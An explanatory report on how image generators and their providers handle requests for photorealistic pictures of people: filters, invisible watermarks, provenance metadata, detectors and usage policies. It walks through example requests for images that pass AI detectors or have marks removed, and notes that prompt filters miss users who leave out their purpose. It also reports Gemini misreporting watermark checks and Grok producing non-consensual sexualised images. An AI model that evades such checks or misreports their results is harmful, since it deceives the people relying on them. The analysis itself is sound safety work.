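# How image generators should handle requests for pictures of people that pass as real photographs

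## The requests, and the parts of a generator that can respond to them

An image generator is a program that turns a written description, sometimes with an uploaded picture, into a new image. Many people use a hosted service such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, which makes the image on the company's servers, so the company can check both the request and the result before the user sees the image. Others download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run without the developer's checks.

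The better generators now make photorealistic pictures of people, meaning ones that look as though a camera took them, whether or not they fool anyone. An advertiser can use one in place of a photo shoot, a film-maker can use one to plan a scene, and others can use one to deceive people. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the safety document for one such generator, acknowledged that the generator's greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes. Deepfakes are AI-made or AI-altered media that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Providers disagree about what to do when a user wants a picture that nobody could tell from a photograph. They can make it and mark it invisibly, refuse when the user asks to conceal or deceive, or insist on visible labels and less realism.

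Much depends on what the user actually asked for. Five example requests show the range:

- A: a laughing customer in a café, an invented woman, "like a real phone photo". The user owns the café and wants an advertisement.
- B: the same picture, but it must pass an AI detector.
- C: an invented man standing in a flooded living room. The user means to send the picture to an insurer with a claim.
- D: a named real person somewhere that person never was.
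- E: no new picture at all. The user uploads a finished AI image and wants the mark that identifies it as AI-made taken out.

Request A is routine. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* tells users to describe the subject, composition, style and constraints they want, and "like a real phone photo" is a style. Request D resembles well-known real cases. On 7 July 2026 an account on X posted a picture that appeared to show Mitch McConnell, the senior US senator from Kentucky, on life support. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, traced it to OpenAI's tools. Unlike A, B and C, which involve invented people, D also uses a real person's likeness, meaning their recognisable appearance. OpenAI advises users to make sure they have permission for that.

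### Four things "undetectable" can mean

A user who asks for an "undetectable" picture may only want good craft, such as skin with pores, believable light and the right number of fingers. Or the user may want an image with no visible label, meaning no logo or caption identifying it as AI-made. The user may also want to deceive viewers into believing something false about the world, such as that a room flooded or a senator is dying. Finally, the user may want software that looks for signs of AI to find none.

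| Request | Good craft | No visible label | Deceiving a viewer | Defeating a machine check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, café customer | Asked for | Probably wanted | Arguable: viewers may think she exists | Not asked for |
| B, same, past a detector | Asked for | Probably wanted | Depends on the use | Asked for |
| C, flood claim | Needed | Needed | The purpose | Needed only if the insurer checks |
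| D, real person | Needed for a hoax, less so for satire | Needed for a hoax | Depends on the use | Not asked for |
| E, mark removal | Already settled | Asked for, if the mark is a visible one | Depends on the use | Asked for, if software reads the mark |

These can occur separately. A crude fake can deceive thousands of people who never run a check, and a researcher may want an image that gets past a detector only to test the detector, without deceiving anyone. B and E are concealment requests, which explicitly ask for an image that hides its AI origin from viewers, platforms or detectors. C depends on concealment just as much, but its author doesn't need to mention it. Craft and machine checks tend to appear in the wording of a request, but deception depends on what happens to the picture afterwards, and a generator has to respond before that.

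### Inside a hosted generator

A prompt filter checks each request and can block it before the model makes an image. In OpenAI's account of Images 2.0, classifiers read the text at this stage and refuse requests that break policy. If the user behind request C carelessly includes the words "for my insurance claim", the filter has evidence of the purpose. A slightly more careful user would leave them out, and the filter would receive only a description of a man in a flooded room, which a charity appeal, a film storyboard or a leaflet on flood safety might equally need. Even a better filter could not recover a purpose the user never typed, though other evidence, such as earlier messages or a pattern of use across an account, might hint at it.

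The model comes next, and it can do more than fulfill or decline a request. Images 2.0 has a "thinking" mode, which OpenAI trained to turn a harmful request into a safe one and carry out the safe version. When OpenAI tested prompts written to draw out forbidden pictures, 22.0% of the images from the ordinary mode broke policy, compared with 6.7% from the thinking mode. However, the model has no more information about the user's life than the filter had.

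An output filter checks the finished picture before the user sees it. In OpenAI's system, the same monitor also checks the text and images that users submit, which matters for E, where the user supplies a picture. Each filter catches some violations that the other misses. Of 3,112 test images from the ordinary mode, OpenAI's automated grader classified 685 as policy violations. The prompt filter caught 529 of those and the output filter caught 598. Together they caught 658 and missed 27, while the prompt filter alone would have missed 156.

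That is a good score on a deliberately hard test, but it has limited bearing on request C. The test covered all the categories OpenAI tracks, such as violence and sexual content, and the grader judged the images. A picture of a man beside a ruined sofa shows no violation, because the wrongdoing is in the claim form. An output filter is better suited to request D, because the famous face is visible in the image, although the image alone doesn't show whether it is a joke among friends or a hoax.

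Once the image has passed, the provider can mark it in up to three ways.

C2PA metadata is a signed record of an image's provenance, meaning where it came from and how it was made or changed. The record travels with the image file and follows an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Many companies call it Content Credentials. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification uses digital signatures so that anyone can verify who issued the record and detect tampering. For the flood picture, the record might list the issuer (OpenAI), the model, and the minute of creation. Cameras and newsrooms can attach these records too, so readers have to check a record's contents to see whether it identifies the image as AI-generated.

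An invisible watermark is a change to an image's pixels that people cannot see but a matching tool can detect. The best-documented example is Google's SynthID, which OpenAI has also added to its images since May 2026. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes it as two functions trained together. An encoder *f* takes a finished image *x* and returns a slightly altered copy *f(x)*. A decoder *g* takes any image and returns +1 for "watermark present" or −1 for "absent". Training pushes *g(f(x))* towards +1 and *g(x)* towards −1, while keeping the visible difference between *x* and *f(x)* below a small limit ε. Lowering ε makes the watermark harder to see but more fragile. The developers tested invisibility partly on themselves, by viewing the original and the marked copy side by side. They aimed for the team to pick out the marked copy only about half the time, as they would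 by guessing.

Because the encoder works on finished images, Google can use it with any of its generators. The watermark can also hold a short message. The version Google offers partners stores 136 bits, enough to distinguish one customer or generator from another but far too little for a history of the file. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) therefore presents metadata and watermarks as complements, with metadata holding more detail but tending to be lost more easily.

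The remaining mark is the visible label, a sign, logo or text showing that the image was made with AI, which viewers can see without a tool. In March 2026, when X users shared pictures of American soldiers supposedly captured by Iran, PolitiFact pointed out that some still had the Gemini logo in the bottom right corner. OpenAI tells its customers that metadata and watermarks do not replace any visible notice they may have to give their audience.

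None of these marks records why an image was made. OpenAI's provenance signals include no details of the user, the organisation or the prompt, so the marks on the images of the café customer and the flooded living room would differ in little more than the time. This protects the privacy of ordinary users, but it also means that nobody can tell from the marks whether an image was made for an advertisement or a fraud.

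Requests B and E go through the same stages, but they are unusual in stating part of their aim outright. The prompt filter can detect phrases such as "must pass an AI detector" or "take the mark out", but not the reason behind them. With E, a provider could also run its own decoder on the uploaded picture to check whether there is a mark to protect.

### After the image leaves

If the flood picture gets past the generator's safeguards and the user sends it to the insurer and posts it on a social platform, four kinds of checker may examine it.

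The platform receives the file with a caption, an account history and, later, other users' reactions, so it has far more evidence of the image's purpose than the generator had. But an ordinary upload or download can remove metadata that helps show where the image came from.

A viewer, in this case the insurer's claims handler, has even more information, including the policy, the address, the date of the alleged flood and perhaps the weather records. But the handler can't reliably tell by looking whether a camera took the picture.

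A detector is a program that estimates from an image's features whether AI made it, without relying on a mark. It can therefore examine pictures from any generator, including open-weight models that add no mark. But its answer is a guess, which Gowal and colleagues distinguish sharply from provenance. They consider detectors generally less reliable than watermarks, and note that even a correct verdict of "AI-made" doesn't identify which system made the image. They work for Google, which has a watermark to promote, but the distinction between a guess and provenance holds regardless.

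A verification tool checks an image for marks that its maker is known to add. OpenAI runs one on a public web page. Google added one to the Gemini app in November 2025 (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*) and launched a separate public site on 7 October 2026. The site covers Google's tools and those of industry partners (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). *Google's AI detection website is now available* (Bell, 2026) lists OpenAI and Apple among the companies whose content the site flags.

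A claims handler could use any of these to check a single suspicious picture, but checking every claim would be harder. OpenAI lets developers run automatic checks for free up to a limit, which it raises for newsrooms, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators. Commercial fraud prevention doesn't currently qualify for the higher limit, so the insurer in request C would have to stay within the default one.

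The provider knows that the image is AI-made but has only the user's word about its purpose. The insurer can see the purpose on the claim form but can't be sure where the image came from. The provider can use a mark to tell the insurer that the image is AI-made, but this works only if the mark is still there when the image arrives and somebody reads it correctly.

Reading a watermark can also go wrong. In January 2026 The Intercept asked Gemini about a picture of an arrested activist that the White House had doctored to show her in tears. Gemini first attributed the picture to Google's AI, then called it authentic on a second attempt, and on a third concluded that Google's AI had not made it. In July *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results* (Schenk, 2026) reported both false positives and false negatives when a user checked several files in one chat. The watermark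 may not have been at fault in either case. Kohli and Richardson explained that Gemini checks for SynthID and then composes an answer with its own reasoning, and a chatbot can misreport a correct result. The interface in OpenAI's *Content provenance* guide avoids that risk by returning the metadata result and the watermark result as two separate entries with no overall verdict.

### Why a missing mark does not make a photograph

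When a verification tool finds a mark, the mark is rarely there by accident, though someone might have forged it. A valid signature requires the issuer's secret key, and engineers set a watermark decoder so that it almost never detects a mark in an unmarked picture. But people tend to conclude too much from the finding. Someone who touches up a real photograph with an AI editing tool may get back a marked file, even though the scene is still real. In June 2026, OpenAI told users that a signal meant its tools had generated the image. By November it said only that one of its tools had likely processed the content, and added that the signal does not show how much the tool contributed, who used it or why.

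A missing mark supports almost no conclusion about an image's origin. The image may come from a camera, another company's generator, an open-weight model, or an older product that added no marks, or it may have lost its marks since. OpenAI's tool therefore draws no conclusion when it finds no marks. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that a missing SynthID watermark means Google's AI did not create or edit the image, but later says that a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations. These statements contradict each other, and the second is the one to rely on.

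OpenAI's tool found a SynthID watermark in the life-support picture of Senator McConnell, which more or less settled where the picture came from. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reported that the fact-checking site Snopes had also found the watermark in a viral hospital hoax after people had screenshotted and reshared it. Then on 12 July McConnell's office released a photograph of him in a rehabilitation facility, and social media users called that fake too. McCullough (2026), in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, ran it through the OpenAI and Google tools. Neither found a signal, but that could not settle whether the photograph was real. McCullough had to consult two forensic experts, who found no trace of AI, and look for evidence outside the pixels. The most telling evidence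 was the newspaper in the senator's hand, which matched that Sunday's sports page of *The Washington Post*.

An example with invented figures illustrates the sizes involved. An insurer receives 900 photographs and 100 AI-made images, and checks whether each picture is AI-made. A false positive is a photograph that the check flags as AI-made, and a false negative is an AI-made image that it fails to flag. The detector flags 90% of the AI-made images and wrongly flags 5% of the photographs. Of the 100 AI-made images, 60 come from generators whose marks the verification tool can read, and the mark is still readable in 50 of those. The tool wrongly flags one photograph in a thousand, the false positive rate at which Gowal and colleagues compare watermarking systems.

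| | AI-made, flagged | AI-made, missed (false negatives) | Photographs, flagged (false positives) | Photographs, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 90 | 10 | 45 | 855 |
| Verification tool | 50 | 50 | about 1 | about 899 |

The detector finds more of the fakes than the verification tool does, but 45 of the 135 pictures it flags are real photographs, so 45 honest customers come under suspicion. The verification tool wrongly flags almost no one, but it misses 50 fakes, half the total. In 10 of those misses, it failed to read a mark that the generator had added. In the other 40, "no mark found" was correct, because the tool checks only for known marks, but the insurer needed to know whether the picture was fake.

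Engineers can trade missed detections for false positives, or the reverse, by moving the threshold at which a decoder or detector reports a positive result. They can also let the tool abstain on doubtful images, as Google's does when it returns "unclear" for some very simple pictures and very small edits. Even a tool with a low false positive rate can harm the person whose image it mislabels. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's tool had labelled five images from politicians as "made or edited" with AI when the people who posted them denied it, and Google then updated the tool. According to The Decoder's summary, *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study from early 2026, modelled 60 combinations of authentication methods, judged that only 20 gave high-confidence results, and recommended that public tools display nothing weaker.

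In the example, a clean result does lower the chance that a picture is AI-made, from one in ten before the check to about one in nineteen among the 949 pictures that the verification tool passed. But the size of that drop depends on how many of the fakes came from generators that add marks, which no insurer knows. The example also assumes that dishonest claimants choose their generators as everyone else does, while a person planning request C has every reason to choose one that leaves no mark.

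## What image providers allow, forbid and mark

A claims handler can read a mark only if the generator's provider chose to add one. The provider's rules also determine whether the user was allowed to make the picture or remove the mark. This section compares the general rules of seven providers and some narrower documents from an eighth, Meta. All seven sets of rules forbid fraud, either by name or by forbidding illegal use, and none forbids photorealistic pictures of invented adults as such. They differ most on how to treat users who want to hide that AI made a picture but show no sign of wanting to cheat anyone.

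OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect in their current form on 20 November, and its *Terms of Use* (2026) and *Service terms* (2026) add further clauses. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is nearly two years old. Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026), which covers the FLUX models, and Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) also apply to copies that people run themselves. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, now publishes its policy under the name SpaceXSI (2026). The other general rules are Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* and the generative AI guidelines of Adobe (2026), the maker of Photoshop. The table also includes Meta, which announced a new generator in July in *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), for its consent checks, labels and marks.

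| Provider | Real people | Hiding that AI made the image | Tampering with marks | Marks on its images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Consent needed if the likeness "could confuse authenticity", and for any likeness taken from an upload | No presenting output as human-made | No clause for images, but a general ban on circumventing safeguards | C2PA metadata and SynthID; a visible label only if the user asks |
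| Google | No impersonation without disclosure "in order to deceive" | No claiming that only a human made it, "in order to deceive" | No specific clause | C2PA metadata and SynthID; an optional visible logo |
| Black Forest Labs | Verified consent needed for sexual, degrading, fraudulent or misleading depictions | Disclosure needed if a false depiction is likely to deceive | Banned, along with tools for it | Policy refers to C2PA metadata and watermarks |
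| SpaceXSI | No deceptive impersonation, sexualised edits or "false light" | Users must be transparent about using AI | Banned | Policy refers to metadata and watermarks |
| Midjourney | No images that could be used to harass, defame or harm | No intentionally misleading recipients about an image's "nature or source" | No specific clause | – |
| Adobe | No impersonation or breach of privacy or publicity rights | No deceptive content that could lead to real-world harm | Banned for Content Credentials | Content Credentials, which Adobe "may" attach |
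| Meta | Identity check on photos supplied for AI images of oneself | Users must sometimes label AI content on Meta's platforms | – | Invisible watermark; visible marks and metadata also in use |
| Stability AI | No impersonation without consent or legal right | No pretending that a human made it | No specific clause | Commitment to include provenance by default |

A dash means only that the table has no clause or mark to give. The company's other documents may have one.

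### Invented adults

Asking for a realistic picture does not in itself break any of these rules. OpenAI's likeness rule protects "someone's" likeness and Google's impersonation rule protects an individual "living or dead", so neither covers an invented person like the laughing woman in the café. Midjourney bans nudity and gore, and Stability AI bans sexual content, but a cartoon could break those rules as easily as a photorealistic picture.

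OpenAI, Midjourney and Black Forest Labs forbid using their tools for political campaigning, whether or not anyone is deceived. For example, a party could not use them to make a picture of an invented nurse for a campaign leaflet, even with a large caption saying that AI had made it. Google's policy does not ban campaigning. It forbids misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes, and only when the user intends to deceive.

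Black Forest Labs comes closest to limiting realism itself. It forbids content that "falsely represents events, things or people" in a way likely to deceive a reasonable viewer, unless the user makes "appropriate or lawful disclosures". The test depends on the viewer's likely reaction, not the user's motives, so a café owner who doesn't mean to fool anyone could in principle fail it. The owner could reasonably argue that people are used to models in advertisements, and that a reasonable viewer probably doesn't care whether the woman in the picture really drinks there. That defence is much weaker if the advertisement gives her a name and a quotation about the coffee. The policy does not define an appropriate disclosure, and an invisible mark may not count as one for a viewer who never checks.

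OpenAI openly chose to base its rules on purpose rather than appearance. When it released image generation in its GPT-4o model in March 2025, it relaxed several restrictions. Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, described a shift "from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach" meant to prevent real-world harm (quoted in Willison, 2025). She added that employees of AI labs should not be the arbiters of what people may create. For the café owner, this approach is plainly better than a blanket refusal. But it requires a company to make precise judgements about harm when it may have no evidence of any, as with the flood picture.

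### Real people and consent

OpenAI has two consent rules, and which applies depends on how the user makes the picture. The usage policies forbid using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The service terms are stricter for features that accept pictures as input. Users of those features may not reproduce anyone's likeness without "express consent and all necessary rights", even if the result would fool nobody. For example, a user who uploads a colleague's photograph and asks for a recognisable cartoon of him as a medieval king needs his consent. But someone who only types a description of a famous politician as a medieval king probably doesn't need the politician's consent, because nobody would take the result for a photograph.

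OpenAI has also relied on public figures to opt out of being depicted. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), guidance from July 2025 known from a mirrored copy, explained that the 4o generator could often depict a public figure from a text prompt. Public figures who objected could fill in a form.

Google's rule is narrower, forbidding impersonation only if the user both omits an explicit disclosure and means to deceive. Google may also make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm. A director planning a drama about a dead president would be safe on either ground. Google's help page on enforcement, also titled *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, lists using someone's image without their consent among the things Google looks for, but the policy itself requires consent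 only where the law does.

Black Forest Labs demands more proof of consent than any other provider ("verified, documented, and informed"), but that clause covers only realistic depictions that are sexual, degrading, defamatory, fraudulent, misleading or otherwise abusive. SpaceXSI forbids deceptive impersonation and portraying a person in a false light, a term from American privacy law for giving a misleading impression of someone. Midjourney forbids imagery of real people that "could be used to" harass, defame or harm them. Read literally, that covers almost any realistic picture of a politician, since anyone could add a defamatory caption, though the company presumably doesn't read it that way.

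Adobe relies on existing rights, including publicity rights, which let people control the commercial use of their name and face. Its stock image marketplace is stricter than its generator. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* bars contributors from selling generative AI images for commercial use that refer to a known person by name.

A provider also needs a way to find out whether the person pictured agreed. The simplest method is to ask the user, as OpenAI did in Sora, a video product it withdrew in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users who uploaded pictures of people first had to attest that those people had consented. Sora also let people register their own likeness as a "character" and decide who could use it, which is better evidence of consent than a stranger's word. When users make AI images of themselves,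 Meta compares the photos they supply with live photos taken during setup to check that they show the same person (Meta, 2025). It converts the faces into numerical summaries and promises to delete these within seconds. This check can stop a user from passing off someone else's photo as their own, but it cannot show whether the other person consented.

Meta launched Muse Image on 7 July 2026 with a feature that let anyone who knew the username of a public Instagram account generate pictures with the owner's face. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *Ex-Muse Me?* (2026), Meta did not notify the owners, and it included public accounts unless their owners opted out. After objections from users and organisations, including the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA, Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July, according to *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI*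 (2026) by the law firm CMS. OpenAI's clause on uploaded pictures would have required users to get each person's express consent before generating such pictures.

### Hiding that AI made the picture

Some of these rules forbid only lying about a picture's origin, while others can also apply to users who say nothing about it.

Google's clause forbids misrepresenting provenance by claiming that content "was created solely by a human, in order to deceive". The user must therefore claim that no AI was involved, and must do so to deceive. A retoucher who spent two hours on a generated portrait and tells a client "I made this" might not break it. OpenAI's terms of use are broader, since they forbid representing output as human-generated when it was not, whatever the reason. (Users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area have separate terms.) Stability AI similarly bans misleading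 end users by "pretending it was made by a human".

Midjourney tells users not to "intentionally mislead recipients of generated images about their nature or source". Users who intend to mislead can break this rule without making a specific false claim. Captioning a generated picture "taken on my phone" would break it, and cropping the context from a post might too.

SpaceXSI's text goes furthest, listing "not being transparent regarding your use of AI" as a violation in its own right, without mentioning purpose or harm. Taken literally, it forbids the café owner from printing the advertisement without a caption. But the examples that follow are phishing, fake accounts and passing off the company's service as one's own, so the clause is probably aimed at worse conduct than the café owner's.

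None of these clauses mentions detectors. OpenAI's July 2025 guidance came closest to a direct rule on requests to hide AI use. It forbade using the company's image tools to defraud, scam or mislead, and added that this "includes taking steps to obscure or hide the use of AI technology". That sentence would have covered a request for a picture that passes an AI detector, though perhaps only when the user meant to mislead someone, since it appears under a heading about misleading content.

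The sentence comes from guidance written when Sora was still running, and it shouldn't be read as OpenAI's current rule. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its usage policies with a single set for all its products, and neither the current policies nor the terms of use contain the sentence. OpenAI may have dropped the idea, or it may think the general ban on "deceit" covers it. These positions differ because a ban on deceit could still allow a user to hide the use of AI for an honest reason.

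### Tampering with marks

Three of the companies explicitly forbid tampering with marks. Black Forest Labs has the broadest clause, under which users may not "circumvent, remove, alter, suppress, or otherwise interfere with" C2PA metadata, watermarks or other provenance signals on their outputs, or develop or distribute tools for doing so. SpaceXSI forbids stripping, altering or circumventing embedded metadata or watermarks. Adobe's guidelines of May 2026 state that users "must not remove, alter, or disable any Content Credentials". The previous version had only explained that Adobe might attach them, as the commentary site Somantix Ledger pointed out.

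None of the three makes an exception for a good purpose. This makes the rule easy to apply, since nobody has to guess at a motive, but it also means that a designer who removes a mark because a client's software can't handle it breaks the rule just as a fraudster does. Adobe's sentence protects only Content Credentials and does not mention invisible watermarks.

OpenAI explicitly forbids customers to remove signs of AI origin from synthetic voices, but not from pictures. Customers who use its Prompt-to-Voice feature must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, and must not "intentionally remove or alter OpenAI-provided indicators of AI origin". The section on images in the same document has no matching sentence, although OpenAI puts two marks on its images. For images, there is only the general ban on circumventing safeguards and the ban in the terms of use on bypassing "any protective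 measures or safety mitigations". OpenAI announced its watermarks as a safety measure, so these bans very likely cover them, but users have to infer this.

Google's position is weaker still, even though it developed the SynthID watermark. Its policy forbids circumventing "abuse protections or safety filters" and gives the example of manipulating a model into breaking the rules. A watermark doesn't block anything, so this wording may not cover removing one. Stability AI's policy likewise forbids bypassing product safeguards but doesn't mention marks.

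The rules may also fail to cover marks on images from other sources. A mark on an image made with Gemini is not one of OpenAI's safeguards, even if a user uploads the image to ChatGPT and asks it to remove the mark. Black Forest Labs' clause covers signals on its own outputs. SpaceXSI lists tampering among the ways of harming its own service, which suggests the same limit. Adobe's "any Content Credentials" could include those attached by a camera or another company's generator, but the sentence before it is about credentials that Adobe adds.

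### How OpenAI came to use Google's watermark

In 2024 OpenAI began marking images from DALL·E 3, its generator at the time, with metadata called Content Credentials, and joined the steering committee of the coalition behind the C2PA standard. It later added Content Credentials to the output of its newer image generator and Sora. It also experimented with its own marks, including a visible watermark in Sora and an unnoticeable watermark in the audible range in Voice Engine, a speech tool. In 2024 it previewed a classifier intended to recognise OpenAI's images without a mark.

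On 19 May 2026 OpenAI announced that it would add Google's SynthID watermark, through a partnership with Google, to images made with ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface, as a backup in case metadata is lost. At about the same time it became a "conforming" generator under the C2PA programme, to give platforms a trusted way to read its metadata and pass it on. It also previewed a public verification tool, which at launch recognised only OpenAI's own content. On 31 July it extended both the watermark and the tool to audio.

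Adopting a rival's watermark was a sensible choice. If every company invented its own, a claims handler would need a separate tool to read each one, and platforms would have to support them all. But two of the largest providers now depend on SynthID, so a weakness in it would affect both.

ChatGPT's images have no visible label unless the user asks for one, and a person planning the flood claim will not ask. A help page from OpenAI suggests wording for the request, but OpenAI warns that a visible label is no substitute for the machine-readable marks. OpenAI was stricter with video. Every Sora video carried both visible and invisible signals, and videos made from uploaded pictures of people always had a watermark when shared.

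### How Google made its logo optional

Until August 2026, Gemini put a visible logo on the pictures it made. Some users disliked it for reasons unrelated to deception. One developer complained on Google's forum, in a post titled *Regression*, that the star-shaped mark was ruining video projects. The developer was using Gemini's images in Flow, Google's video tool, which treated the star as an object in the scene, so it persisted, moved or warped from frame to frame, a problem the invisible watermark had not caused.

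Josh Woodward, the Google vice-president in charge of Gemini, then asked users for their biggest complaints. Removing the visible mark was among the ten most popular requests, according to Android Authority's *Google now lets you remove the watermark from Gemini's creations* (2026). On 14 August Google introduced a "Media watermark" setting, which users can turn on or off. It covers images, videos and music. Thurrott (2026) reported that Google was bringing it first to Gemini and Flow, then to Search. The logo stays in countries whose laws require a visible mark, such as China.

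Woodward called the change a "papercut fixed", meaning a small annoyance removed. He also described it as a balance "between creative control and safety", in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* (2026). Users still cannot switch off Google's SynthID watermark or the C2PA metadata. Kohli and Richardson had announced only in November 2025 that Google would embed this metadata in images from its Nano Banana Pro model in the Gemini app, its cloud service and Google Ads.

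TechRadar said the change brought Gemini into line with ChatGPT and would make AI images harder to spot. The second point has some merit, because in March the logo let people identify some of the fake pictures of captured American soldiers without a tool. Anyone making such a picture can now turn the logo off first, leaving only a mark that people have to run a check to find. A determined hoaxer could always get around the logo, but those pictures show that some people don't bother, and the setting has made hiding it effortless.

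Invisible marks can lead to a visible label if a platform reads them. Meta adds an "AI info" label to ordinary posts when it finds signals that another company's tool created the picture. If the signals indicate only that AI modified it, Meta puts the information in a menu instead. So the café picture, made with ChatGPT and posted on Instagram, might get a label the owner didn't request. Meta also marks its own output. *Watermarking and Metadata for GenAI Transparency at Scale* describes visible and invisible watermarks, C2PA metadata and IPTC metadata (a standard from the news industry) as methods in use at Meta and elsewhere. For Muse Image, Meta uses an invisible watermark named Content Seal, which The Decoder (2026) described as surviving screenshots and compression.

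Stability AI promised in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* to "include content provenance by default" in any image or video from its models.

### The five requests under the rules

The next table applies the seven general policies to the example requests. It assumes that the person in request D has not consented and that the provider itself added the mark in request E. "Depends" means that the policy's text does not settle the request without more facts about the user's purpose or the audience.

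| Provider | A: café customer | B: same, past a detector | C: flood claim | D: real person | E: mark removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allows | Depends | Bans | Bans if it could pass as real | Probably bans |
| Google | Allows | Depends | Bans | Bans if undisclosed and meant to deceive | Depends |
| Black Forest Labs | Allows, perhaps with disclosure | Depends | Bans | Bans if misleading or abusive | Bans |
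| SpaceXSI | Probably allows | Probably bans | Bans | Bans if deceptive or in a false light | Bans |
| Midjourney | Allows | Depends | Bans | Bans if harmful or deceptive | Depends |
| Adobe | Allows | Depends | Bans | Bans impersonation and breaches of rights | Bans for Content Credentials |
| Stability AI | Allows | Depends | Bans | Bans impersonation | Depends |

The providers' written rules are clearest on Request C. SpaceXSI explicitly forbids fabricating "evidence". But the user has a strong incentive not to mention the claim, so the generator may have no grounds to apply the rule.

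Request B is the hardest to settle from the texts, and the answer depends largely on who runs the detector. If the café owner wants to advertise on a site that rejects AI images and screens for them, getting the picture past the screen misleads the site about the picture's source. That breaks Midjourney's rule and arguably OpenAI's ban on deceit. A university laboratory that wants difficult test images for its own detector deceives nobody, and Google's policy provides for scientific exceptions. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing", but that seems aimed at people who probe OpenAI's systems, not someone else's detector. A third user might type the same words as the other two simply out of fear that a detector will wrongly flag the advertisement.

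For request D, small changes in the picture matter more than the choice of provider. A realistic image of a senator in a hospital bed, posted as news, breaks every policy in the table. Most of the policies allow a picture of the senator on a dragon, provided the user starts from text and the result isn't abusive. Cases between these are harder, such as a believable picture of a politician eating in an expensive restaurant, made as satire and posted without a caption. It could confuse people about its authenticity, which is OpenAI's test. Google's test is whether the user meant to deceive, and the user would deny that.

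The right response to Request E depends heavily on the kind of mark. A Gemini user who wants the logo removed from a finished picture could have turned it off in a setting before generating the picture, so it is hard to see what a refusal would protect. There is a stronger case for refusing to remove the invisible watermark, because Google gives users no option to remove it and relies on it to justify making the logo optional. However, Google's written policy mentions neither mark.

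### Rules on paper and products in use

Users may be able to make images that a provider's policy forbids, because filters and the model determine what the system will produce. Midjourney warns users that if the system doesn't block an input automatically, that "does not necessarily mean that it is allowed".

The widest gap between policy and practice appeared at xAI in January 2026. The company's acceptable use policy, xAI (2025), published a year earlier, asked customers to use the service in a way "responsible and safe for humanity". Researchers found that Grok was producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. On 9 January the company limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make such pictures but did not stop subscribers from making them. Five days later xAI announced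 technical measures to prevent the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. These applied to subscribers too, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

The current SpaceXSI policy forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons". This is better than a general appeal to be responsible, but the January case suggests that the technical block matters more. That case concerned sexual abuse, where the offence is visible in the picture, while deceptive pictures of clothed people contain fewer visible signs for a filter to detect.

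OpenAI's products have also made pictures that its rules forbid. One was the July 2026 picture of Senator McConnell on life support, the kind of likeness that "could confuse authenticity". OpenAI doesn't mention the likeness rule in its list of changes for the latest revision, so the rule was presumably in force at the time. One failure isn't enough to judge how often the filters succeed, but it shows that readers can't infer from the table what a generator will refuse.

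Providers can act against a user's account after a picture has been made. Google combines automated systems with human review, notifies users of confirmed violations, and may restrict the accounts of repeat offenders, who can appeal. OpenAI can withdraw access and also hears appeals. Adobe may review prompts and results automatically or manually, and Midjourney threatens to ban people who misuse its editing tool, without refunding them. In the flood claim, someone would have to tell the provider what happened, most likely the insurer. The insurer can complain to the right company only if it knows which generator made the picture, which a surviving mark could reveal.

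Providers are even less able to enforce their policies on open-weight models. Stability AI applies its policy to people who host its models themselves, and Black Forest Labs applies its own to modified versions of FLUX. Stability AI's stated penalty is to suspend or end the user's access, but a copy already on the user's computer will keep working.

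## The case for making the realistic image and marking it invisibly

The providers' published rules already lean towards this approach, since they allow photorealistic pictures of invented adults and forbid fraud. A provider that applied it fully would make the picture, always add marks that the user cannot switch off, and act against users only after someone showed that they had misused a picture.

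On this argument, whether a realistic picture deceives depends on how it is presented and what its audience takes it to show. The same photorealistic image of a man in a flooded living room could appear in a charity appeal, captioned as an illustration, or in a fraudulent insurance claim. The provider has to respond to the request before the caption or claim form exists and before any audience has seen the picture. Refusing all realistic images would therefore stop the charity as well as the fraudster, while refusing only requests that state a bad purpose would miss fraudsters who don't state one. An invisible mark works the same way whatever the user intends, so the provider can add it without guessing the user's purpose.

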